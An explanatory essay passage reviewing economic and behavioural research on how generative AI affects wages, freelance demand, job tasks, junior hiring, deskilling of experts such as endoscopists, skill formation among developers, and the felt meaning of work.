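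Two of the tasks that lost value, developing models and explaining technical details, are close to problem translation. Analysts often model how a company works to find out what software it needs, and explaining technical details helps a client understand what to ask for. Employers now pay less for such explanations, possibly because chatbots can give them at any hour. The match with problem translation is loose, though, because "develop models" could also cover building a statistical model, which is execution.

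A task's price may also partly reflect who does it. Companies tend to ask their most senior staff to advise others, so the price of advising may depend partly on their seniority, which can differ a great deal between two people of the same age. Job advertisements also record what an employer wanted when it was hiring, and the job may have changed since. The falling prices could also have causes other than AI. For example, the spread of cloud services could explain equally well why setting up computer systems and networks lost value.

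### New tasks for the same pay

Denmark has better records of what happens to individual workers. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) links a late-2024 survey of about 25,000 people to official records of their monthly earnings and hours up to December 2024. The respondents worked in 11 occupations with many tasks that AI chatbots can speed up, including accounting, law, marketing, software development and teaching.

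Humlum and Vestergaard can rule out that using chatbots has changed workers' earnings by more than 2% on average. Workers who used chatbots with their employer's encouragement earned about 9% more than similar people who neither used them nor were encouraged to, and users without encouragement earned about 4% more. But both gaps existed before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and the groups' earnings have grown at about the same rate since, so the gaps are not evidence that chatbots raised pay.

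Chatbots did change some users' tasks. About 17% of users whose employers promoted AI had taken on entirely new tasks because of it, as had about 8% of users whose employers had done nothing to promote it. Roughly 35% of the new AI-related tasks involved reviewing AI output or dealing with ethics and compliance, and 26% involved fitting chatbots into the workplace. Most of the rest involved generating ideas, text or analysis with AI.

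Some of these tasks include specifying, though it isn't a category of its own. Marketing professionals, for example, described prompting a chatbot repeatedly to produce product descriptions, which requires deciding what a good description would achieve. Other new tasks look more like a burden. Among teachers who had never used a chatbot, 10% had new work because of AI, mostly monitoring and responding to their students' use of it.

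People with new AI-related tasks saw no change in earnings compared with similar people who didn't use AI. Neither did daily users or people who said they saved more than an hour a day. New work usually pays better because few people can do it, so either many people could do these tasks or employers had yet to pay more for them. Most Danish workers in these occupations negotiate pay once a year, so they would have had about two chances to do so by the end of 2024.

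An average effect of zero could also mean that gains and losses cancelled out. *Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI* (Freund and Mann, 2025) presents a model in which people who are best at the automated tasks lose pay, while colleagues who are better at the remaining tasks gain. Humlum and Vestergaard checked many groups of users separately, but they had no measure of who was good at specifying. Their method also can't detect a change that affected users and non-users equally.

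Earnings were flat except among people who changed occupation. Chatbot users were more likely to do this after ChatGPT came out, and the earnings of those who did grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed Danes. Only about 3 of those points came from moving into better-paid occupations, and people often change jobs to earn more, so AI may have contributed little to the rest. Most of the extra moves were into IT support and office work, which require no formal qualification. If chatbots helped newcomers do these jobs, they made the necessary expertise less scarce, which is the opposite of what the strong claim requires.

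### What clients want from freelancers

Freelance markets should react faster than salaries, because clients can choose a different person for every project. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (Chin, Kala and colleagues, 2026), a November report by OpenAI and the freelance marketplace Upwork, compared job posts that asked for AI skills, AI tools or improvements to AI output, with posts that did not. Among fixed-price projects in the same category and month, the AI-related posts had budgets about 52% higher.

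Most of this difference seems to come from project size. Among hourly jobs, AI-related posts offered only about 1.5% more per hour, but the people hired worked about 41% more hours in the first 90 days. Together, these would make the total bill about 43% higher. The extra hours would benefit a freelancer with spare time, but they don't suggest that clients are competing for a rare skill.

The projects also combined tasks in less familiar ways. In AI-related posts, 8.4% of task pairs had rarely appeared together before generative AI, compared with 2.4% in other posts. A client might now ask one person to build a chatbot and connect it to an existing app. That person has to work out how the parts fit together, which may include some problem translation.

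Chin and colleagues conclude that value may increasingly lie in "defining the problem", among other things. This is their interpretation, since the data cover only what clients asked for and offered to pay. A client who writes a detailed post has already defined much of the problem. If clients wanted freelancers mainly to define problems, hourly rates should have risen by much more than 1.5%.

Some clients seem to have stopped hiring anyone. Content writing made up 14.5% of the ChatGPT conversations in the study but 1.3% of recent Upwork posts, and over two years posts for it fell more than twice as fast as posts in general. A shop owner who once hired a writer for product descriptions can now tell ChatGPT what they should cover, so no professional is paid to work that out. Categories closer to problem translation have moved in both directions. Between the first halves of 2025 and 2026, the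 share of all posts rose by 0.20 percentage points for marketing and brand strategy but fell by 0.09 for market research and 0.29 for data analysis.

*Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization* (Siddiq and Zhang, 2026) examines which freelancers clients choose on Upwork. The data cover 49,610 freelancers and about 2.26 million contracts from January 2021 to March 2026. For each quarter, Siddiq and Zhang built a model that used each freelancer's self-description, credentials, reputation on the site and hourly rate to predict how many contracts they would get.

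They then divided each prediction among these four kinds of information. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model would predict 20% more contracts than average from a freelancer's reputation alone, 10% more from the hourly rate alone, and 24% more from the two together. Reputation adds 20 points if it is added first and 14 if it is added after the hourly rate, so its share is the average, 17 points. The hourly rate's share is the other 7.

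After ChatGPT came out, the combined contribution of the three skill signals fell by about 7.8% in the job categories most exposed to AI, compared with a category with no exposure. The contribution of price rose by about 1.1%. In the last four quarters, the fall was 10.1% and the rise was 1.8%. Siddiq and Zhang take this as a sign that clients increasingly see freelancers as interchangeable and choose among them on price.

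The 7.8% is weaker evidence than it seems. The contributions have to add up to the predicted number of contracts, which fell by about 7% in the most exposed category, so some contributions had to fall, as Siddiq and Zhang acknowledge. That category is translation between languages. If clients buy fewer translations, a model that can recognise translators from their profiles will predict less work for all of them, however skilled they are. The contribution of their profiles would then fall even if clients cared about skill as much as ever.

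A comparison of stronger and weaker freelancers avoids much of this problem. People whose profiles showed the strongest signals of skill used to get far more contracts than the rest. By the last four quarters, this advantage had shrunk by about 10% more in the most exposed category than in an unexposed one. Demand had also shifted by about 8% from the more expensive half of freelancers to the cheaper half. Over the whole period since ChatGPT's release, that shift was only about 3% and could have been due to chance, so the evidence for it comes entirely from the last four quarters.

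Clients might also care about skill as much as before but find profiles less informative. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) found that a customised cover letter became less of an advantage once AI had made customising easy. The same could be true of freelancers' descriptions of themselves. But Siddiq and Zhang found a similar fall for credentials and reputation, which are harder to produce with a chatbot.

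Competition from newcomers is another possibility. In a Knowledge at Wharton article about their study of 312,143 freelancers, researchers describe new people joining a large platform in great numbers after ChatGPT's release. Siddiq and Zhang included only freelancers who had won a contract in 2022, so any work that later arrivals took would look like a loss of demand in their data. They also took descriptions, credentials and prices from a single date in March 2026. They consider prices stable enough for this, but a freelancer who lost clients and then cut their rate would appear to have charged the lower rate all along.

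Most of the skills on a freelancer's profile are execution skills, such as writing, coding and design. If the strong claim is right, these skills should lose value while the ability to specify becomes more valuable, but the profiles don't measure that ability separately. Reputation is probably the closest measure, because clients tend to give good ratings to people who understood what they wanted. But the contribution of reputation fell by about 2.9%, slightly more than that of self-descriptions or credentials.

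### Different jobs or different tasks

Most workers are not freelancers, and companies can adjust to AI without changing anyone's pay. They can advertise different jobs, or the same jobs with different tasks. To distinguish these two changes, Wang, Wei and Wang (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand*, sampled 9.4 million US job advertisements from January 2021 to June 2025. They used AI models to list the tasks in each advertisement and judge whether generative AI could cut the time for each task by at least half without lowering quality. Each job has an exposure score from 0 to 1. Tasks that an ordinary AI tool could speed up this much count in full, and tasks that would need extra software count half.

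They grouped the jobs by occupation, industry and seniority. If s is a group's share of all advertisements and E its average exposure, the change in overall exposure since 2021 is

Σ Δs·E₂₀₂₁ + Σ s₂₀₂₁·ΔE + Σ Δs·ΔE

where Δ means the change since 2021 and Σ adds up the groups. The first sum is the effect of advertising different jobs, and the second is the effect of changing the tasks within jobs. The third arises when both happen in the same group.

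For example, suppose half of a company's advertisements are for writers, with an exposure of 0.8, and half are for event managers, with an exposure of 0.2. The average is 0.5. Later, only 40% are for writers, and the company has changed the writers' tasks, which lowers their exposure to 0.7. The average is now 0.4. The smaller share of writing jobs lowered it by 0.06, and the change in tasks lowered it by 0.05. The third sum adds back 0.01, because the change in tasks affects a smaller share of jobs.

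Ignoring whether each effect was positive or negative, Wang and colleagues calculated how much of the total movement came from each after mid-2023.

| Advertisements | Different jobs | Different tasks | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junior | 60% | 18% | 22% |
| Intermediate | 48% | 45% | 7% |
| Senior | 71% | 24% | 5% |
| All | 52% | 39% | 9% |

Average exposure fell only slightly, from 0.404 before ChatGPT to 0.389 afterwards. Redesigned tasks account for about two fifths of that fall, which is evidence of task reallocation, at least in what employers ask for. Studies that give every occupation a fixed list of tasks miss this part of the fall.

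The scores also don't show which tasks replaced the old ones. A company that stops asking an analyst to write reports might ask for someone who can find out what clients need, or someone who can visit warehouses and count stock. Either change could lower the job's exposure score. An advertisement that asks for more written specifications could raise it, because AI can draft those quickly. Finding out what clients need and writing specifications are both problem translation, so an increase in that work could raise or lower the score.

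Interest rates may explain some of the change in which jobs companies advertise. Jobs highly exposed to AI are often in finance, information and professional services, where hiring is sensitive to the cost of borrowing. Wang and colleagues cite research by Iscenko and Millet showing that advertisements for such jobs began to fall before ChatGPT's release, when the Federal Reserve was raising rates sharply. Average exposure to AI also peaked in early 2022. When Wang and colleagues removed shifts between sectors, the effect of advertising different jobs shrank but remained, and the effect of redesigned tasks hardly changed.

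Higher interest rates don't as easily explain why the tasks advertised for the same kind of job would change. But companies may have changed how they write advertisements. Siddiq and Zhang cite an experiment by Wiles and Horton in which AI-written drafts made job posts more generic. If recruiters now let AI write the list of duties, some jobs that appear redesigned may involve the same work as before.

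### Fewer young recruits

Hiring has changed most clearly for young people. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen first documented this in August 2025 in "Canaries in the Coal Mine?", and their *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026) extends the data to June 2026. The newer data show that since November 2022, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds has fallen by about 11% in the occupations most exposed to AI and grown by about 10% in less exposed ones. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations is therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace, compared with 15% a year earlier. The gap comes mainly from companies hiring fewer young people, and there is no comparable gap among experienced workers.

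The revised paper also separates occupations by the kind of knowledge they use. Employment has fallen among young workers in occupations that rely heavily on codified knowledge, which people can learn from textbooks and written procedures. It has risen among experienced workers in occupations that rely more on tacit knowledge. This is some of the most encouraging evidence for the strong claim, because people who translate problems well often depend on knowledge they have never written down. But so do people who negotiate contracts, repair machines or notice that a patient looks worse than the chart indicates, so a rise in demand for tacit knowledge could have little to do with translating problems.

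Pay data give the claim less support. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that the adjustment has so far been mainly in employment, with little change in base pay. If employers were competing for a limited number of experienced people who could specify work for AI, those people's pay should eventually rise. These data show no such premium, though some of any increase might come as bonuses or shares, which base pay excludes, and salaries usually change more slowly than hiring.

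Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. The gap remains when they exclude technology companies and when they account for interest rates and remote work, and it kept growing long after interest rates peaked. But it shrinks when they account for education, and some of the divergence began before generative AI was widely used. The gap is also larger in their ADP data than in national surveys. Results that adjust for each company's overall hiring now depend more on the choice of method than before.

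Humlum and Vestergaard found a similar decline among young Danish workers, but it was no larger at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use than at others. If AI were replacing juniors directly, the decline should have been largest at the workplaces using it most. Companies may have hired fewer juniors because they expected AI to do the work later, whether or not they had adopted it yet. The Danish data also end in December 2024, before agents could take over many of the longer tasks that companies used to give new recruits.

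Whatever caused the decline in hiring, it could eventually raise what specifying pays by leaving fewer people with the experience to do it well.

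## What workers lose when they stop doing the work themselves

Higher pay for specifying would help only the people who get to do it, and a company needn't share that work evenly. Harry Braverman, a former coppersmith, made the classic argument about this in *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974). A craftsman works out what to make and then makes it. Braverman called these two parts of work conception and execution, and argued that managers separate them, keeping conception for themselves and a few specialists and leaving everyone else with execution.

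### Who gets to decide

Braverman's main evidence was the scientific management of Frederick Taylor, an engineer who wrote in 1903 that "all possible brain work should be removed from the shop". Taylor's planners studied how skilled men did a job, wrote down the steps and gave workers exact instructions. A company that knows how its work gets done depends less on the people who do it. It also saves money, because it no longer has to pay skilled wages for work that doesn't need skill.

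Computer-controlled machine tools were one of Braverman's later examples. A machinist used to read the drawing, plan the cuts and make them. With the new tools, companies often had a programmer plan the cuts at a desk while an operator loaded and watched the machine. A machinist could have learned the programming, but splitting the job was cheaper.

The claim about AI seems to reverse this history, since machines take over the execution and people keep the conception, but the people who keep it may not be the ones who used to do the execution. Suppose the coffee company has ten branches, each with an analyst who spends 10 hours a week on specifying, 24 on execution and 6 on checking. If agents take over the execution, 100 hours of specifying and 60 of checking remain. But head office could write one specification for all ten branches. If that takes 20 hours a week, the total falls to 80 hours,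 60 of them checking, and the company needs two analysts instead of ten. One might divide the week between specifying and checking, while the other only checks reports against a colleague's specification. If the second analyst sees that the definition of a lost customer makes no sense for ski hotels, they may have no authority to change it.

Nobody has measured how often companies do this. Anthropic found that users make about 70% of the planning decisions, but that figure covers only decisions within a session, and somebody else may have defined the task before the developer opened the session. Catalini and colleagues expect fewer people to check and take responsibility for AI systems' work, and expect those people to be overstretched.

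Agents could also involve more workers in conception. A warehouse manager who once had to wait for head office to commission a study can now ask an agent for one. Perplexity's users often gave its agent work from outside their occupation.

Automation also creates work that needs new skills, which is a broader reply to Braverman. According to MIT's summary of research by Autor, Chin and two colleagues, 18% of US workers between 2011 and 2023 were in jobs introduced since 1970. The MIT Stone Center study traces such jobs to increases in demand at particular places and times, which suggests that expertise grows where it is profitable. These findings are good evidence against a general decline in skill. But the jobs took decades to appear, and an analyst who now only checks reports may not get one.

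### Supervising without practice

People who only supervise may also get worse at supervising. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper mainly about industrial plants and aircraft. Designers automate a process partly because people make mistakes, but they still leave a person to watch for faults and take over when something goes wrong. People's attention fades after about half an hour of watching a display on which almost nothing happens. Taking over is even harder, because the operator needs more skill than usual when the process is behaving strangely, but has had less practice than before automation. Operators also lose their knowledge of the process, because people build that knowledge by acting and seeing what happens.

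Bainbridge noticed that the automated plants of her time relied on supervisors who had once run them by hand, and that later supervisors would lack that experience. The most reliable systems might therefore need the most spending on training, since their operators would get the least practice running them by hand.

An analyst supervising an AI agent, by contrast, usually has hours rather than seconds to look into a strange result, and can ask another AI system for help. Analysts who hand over execution also keep practising specifying tasks, perhaps more than before. *Automation in Human-Machine Networks* (2017) credits Bainbridge with the more hopeful observation that automation gives people new tasks, such as improving the system. Bainbridge's warning therefore applies to problem translation only if specifying well depends on knowledge that comes from execution.

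### Doctors after three months with AI

The best-known evidence that experts lose skill when they work with modern AI comes from four endoscopy centres in Poland. In a colonoscopy, a doctor looks through a camera for growths such as adenomas, which can turn into cancer. In late 2021, the centres introduced an AI system that marks suspicious growths on the screen, and used it in some procedures but not others, depending on the date. Budzyń and colleagues compared procedures done without AI in the three months before the system was introduced with those done without AI in the three months after.

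*Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) summarises the results for the 19 doctors, who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 procedures before the AI system arrived, and in 22.4% of 648 procedures done without AI afterwards, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The number of advanced adenomas per procedure hardly changed, though these are rare enough that the study could have missed a difference.

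AI may not have caused the fall in the detection rate. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani points out that total colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been more hurried or tired. Zhou adds that the study did not report how long the doctors spent looking. A change in the patients probably doesn't explain the result. The share of women dropped from 62% to 55%, and men are more likely to have adenomas, so this change should have raised the detection rate.

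The doctors' results with AI give some support to the workload explanation. Even with the AI system on, they found adenomas in only 25.3% of procedures, according to The ASCO Post's *Routine AI Assistance May Lead to Loss of Skills in Endoscopists*. That is lower than their rate of 28.4% before they had AI. A heavier workload would reduce detection both with and without AI, while a loss of skill would do so only if the AI system failed to make up for it. But the difference between 25.3% and 28.4% is small enough to be chance.

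Osmani also doubts that doctors with about 27 years of experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggests that they may instead have changed their habits, for example by waiting for the system to mark growths. An eye-tracking study cited by Zhou found that doctors' eyes moved over the image less when AI was helping. A habit like that should be easier to reverse than a loss of skill.

A Norwegian trial gives some support to this explanation. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. It counted the procedures in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

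| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven with 100 to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six with more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group was significantly worse after the AI system was gone. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may disappear once doctors stop using AI. But AI never helped the experienced Norwegians find more polyps, so they may not have relied on it enough to lose any skill. Some of the less experienced doctors also did few procedures in the last phase, one of them only 14.

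The evidence from medicine is therefore thin. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill in only one study, the Polish one. Budzyń and colleagues describe their study as a way to generate hypotheses, in a reply published alongside a letter by van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. Kewenig and colleagues cite a study of one high-stakes workplace where early gains from AI initially hid a decline in experts' judgement.

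Van de Sande and colleagues also question whether losing a skill is always harmful. A doctor who puts less effort into spotting growths may put more into deciding what to do about them. They consider this shift safe if hospitals test doctors with and without AI and schedule regular practice with it switched off. Similarly, an analyst may lose nothing important by forgetting how to write database queries, but will write worse specifications after losing the ability to notice that the order records count some offices twice.

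### Learning a new skill with AI

People who never had a skill face a different problem from experts who might lose one. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 developers to do two tasks with Trio, a code library none of them had used. Half, chosen at random, could use a chatbot that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz, without AI, on finding errors, reading code and the ideas behind the library.

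The developers with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and the others 67%, according to Anthropic's summary. The paper also reports the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors. Developers without AI ran into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them on their own, which probably taught them how. Those with AI finished about two minutes sooner on average, but that difference could be due to chance.

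The developers used the chatbot in very different ways, which the averages don't show. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the developers into six groups.

| Use of the chatbot | People | Quiz score | Minutes taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 35% | 22 |
| Had it repeatedly fix or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 |
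| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 |

The 12 people in the last three groups averaged about 69%, slightly more than the developers without AI. So people can apparently use AI without learning less. But the participants chose how to use it, and those who asked for explanations may have been more curious or more able to begin with. The groups are also tiny, and the 86% comes from two people.

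Some developers took up to six minutes to write one question, rereading the instructions and rewording it. Shen and Tamkin think this may have helped them understand the task, and they expect people to learn even less from agents that need fewer questions. If they are right, people can learn something from specifying a task. The lasting benefit of Kewenig and colleagues' goal-setting panels suggests the same.

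The developers took the quiz right after the tasks, so it can't show what they would have known a month later. It also tested the knowledge needed to check code, not the ability to define a problem. The two overlap in places. A developer who knows how Trio handles errors will think to specify what should happen when a record is missing, but that knowledge won't help them find out why the client wants the records.

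### Where juniors learned to define problems

A junior analyst who pulls the coffee company's order records every month will eventually notice, without being taught, that the ski hotels order again every winter. If an agent pulls the records, the company gets its figures sooner, but the junior analyst never sees the pattern.

In Catalini and colleagues' model, people build expertise through routine work, so automating entry-level jobs reduces the number who will be able to check AI systems later. They call this the "Missing Junior Loop". The effect takes years to appear. Suppose an industry has 100 experienced analysts. Each year, five retire and five juniors finish a five-year apprenticeship to replace them. If companies halve their hiring of juniors today, the number of experienced analysts will stay at 100 for five years, because the juniors already in training will replace those who retire.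 It will then fall by 2.5 a year. If companies return to normal hiring after ten years, the number will keep falling for another five years, to 75, while the new juniors train.

No single company has much reason to prevent this, since a junior it trains may leave for a competitor. The employment gap for young workers in exposed occupations could be an early sign of the problem, though the cause of the gap is uncertain.

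Records of AI use are unlikely to give much warning of skill loss. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that these records show people using existing skills but not whether anyone is gaining new ones. In Anthropic's data, intermediate users of Claude Code succeeded almost as often as experts. That might mean people need less training than before, but many of those users probably learned their fields before agents could do the work.

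### Learning without the routine work

Routine work was never a very efficient way to learn. A junior employee might copy figures for months before noticing anything useful. Simulations, AI tutoring or reviewing AI systems' work could teach the same things faster. Catalini and colleagues expect simulated practice to shorten the time it takes to master a skill.

Some experiments suggest that people can use AI and still learn to do the work themselves. In a study described by Kewenig and colleagues, people practised writing cover letters with a tool that showed them good AI-written examples. They put in less effort while practising, but later wrote better letters without help than people who had received personal feedback from human editors. In another study, students who had to come up with their own ideas before consulting an AI system did no better at first, but gained the most on a later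 task without AI. Limits on how students can use AI have also reversed the harm that unrestricted use did to their learning.

Results from medical training are mixed. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors who trained with AI went on to do better on quality measures than those who trained without it, but the study included only six doctors. In Norway, less experienced doctors found more polyps while they had AI, but Pedersen and colleagues found almost no lasting improvement after accounting for which doctor did each procedure.

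*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 people who practised on the competitive programming site Codeforces between 2018 and 2025. Among most users, those whose records looked more like AI-assisted practice tended to improve more slowly. The exception was people linked to the teams for two elite competitions, one for university students and one for schools. Among newer programmers who reached the university competition, those whose practice had shifted most towards apparent AI use tended to do better without AI. The study suggests that qualifying for these competitions filters out people who use AI to avoid practice, leaving those who use it to practise more effectively. If so, AI may help the most committed learners while leaving many others behind.

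Many people find it hard to turn down AI help. In an early trial run for Shen and Tamkin's experiment, 35% of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and about 25% still did after explicit warnings. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found that people solving logic puzzles asked for AI help more often when it cost them less, and that those who asked did worse once it was gone. Some developers avoid agents so that they can learn, but a company that wants trained juniors probably can't rely on their self-control.

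It's also unclear how well simulation can teach problem translation. A flight simulator is useful because engineers know how an aircraft behaves. A person or a model has to decide what a simulated client wants, whereas the manager of the coffee company may not know what they want until the report arrives. Real projects may be better practice. If agents cut the time for a customer study from two months to a week, a junior could define twenty problems in the time it once took to help with two or three, and see what went wrong each time. They would learn less about the order records but much more about managers. None of the experiments above tested this, and it would work only if companies let juniors define real problems and experienced colleagues explained their mistakes.

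### Whether the work still feels worth doing

People value their work for more than the pay. *Replaceable but Employed* (Gans, 2026) models workers who value both producing something useful and the difference their own performance makes. If a machine can do the task just as well, the work is as useful as before but no longer depends on them, so it loses some of its meaning even if the company never uses the machine.

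Suppose, with invented numbers, that a designer would want $70,000 a year for a job that meant nothing to them. They accept $55,000 because being useful is worth $5,000 to them and making a difference is worth $10,000. A machine that could do the job costs $60,000 a year to run, so the company keeps the designer. Once the designer learns that the machine could do the job, they no longer feel that they make a difference, and they want $65,000 to stay. The company switches to the machine, even though it is no cheaper or better than before. The machine's developer could charge almost $65,000 a year, making a profit of nearly $5,000, for work that used to cost the company $55,000.

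If the designer already has a contract for $62,000, they earn $7,000 more than the least they would originally have accepted. That extra pay would offset $7,000 of the lost meaning, and they would leave unless the company paid them another $3,000 to cover the rest. In an earlier version of the paper, Gans shows that a developer may profit just by demonstrating a machine in public, because the demonstration makes the human alternative less attractive.

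Higher pay for specifying therefore might not mean that workers gain. A company would have to pay the designer $10,000 more to keep them, and the designer would be no better off. Specifying may also stay meaningful only as long as people believe that AI systems can't do it.

The model doesn't measure how much meaning people lose. In an experiment described by Brookings, people who saw slogans labelled as AI-made found the task slightly less meaningful and put in clearly less effort, even though the slogans were the same. This is close to the effect Gans describes, but the participants were not doing their own jobs.

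Yidan Yin and three colleagues published an experiment on the effects of using AI in *Scientific Reports* in March 2026. They gave about 270 professionals writing tasks like those in their jobs, according to Penn State's *Passive AI use at work increases feelings of work meaninglessness, study finds*. Some wrote without AI, some developed their own ideas with it, and others had to copy and paste its answers. Those who copied felt nearly 20% less ownership of the result than those who wrote without AI, and rated the work's meaning and their own ability nearly 10% lower. Those who developed their own ideas with AI gave about the same ratings as those who wrote without it.

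At first, the people who copied also rated their enjoyment and satisfaction up to 29% higher. Everyone then wrote a second piece without AI. Those who had copied were now 21% less satisfied with their result than those who had written both pieces themselves, and they still rated their ability and the meaning of the work lower. Yin and colleagues take this as a sign that the damage is hard to undo. But the experiment lasted only 20 to 30 minutes, so it is weak evidence of what years of such work would do. In a conference poster, *Beyond Performance*, Lopez-Rodriguez, Alakbarli and colleagues (2026) also found that using AI reduced meaning and ownership among 408 participants, but less so among those who were satisfied with their jobs.

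The result for people who used AI on their own ideas is encouraging if professionals will specify the work and leave the rest to machines. But these people probably also did some of the writing, so it isn't clear whether the ideas alone would have been enough. *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?* (2026) gives a reason for doubt, since the tasks most exposed to AI tend to be those that workers associate with creativity, happiness and the freedom to decide how to work. For example, a designer who enjoys drawing may not enjoy describing drawings to a machine.

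Participants in *Configuration Work* (2025), a study of people who use language models at work, felt that their work had drifted from producing text to copying, moving and monitoring it, and that they no longer left any trace of themselves in the result. Even those who were very good at prompting felt this way. They also worried that the AI system was steering them toward tasks it could easily automate, often the ones they cared about least, even though no one had decided that it should.
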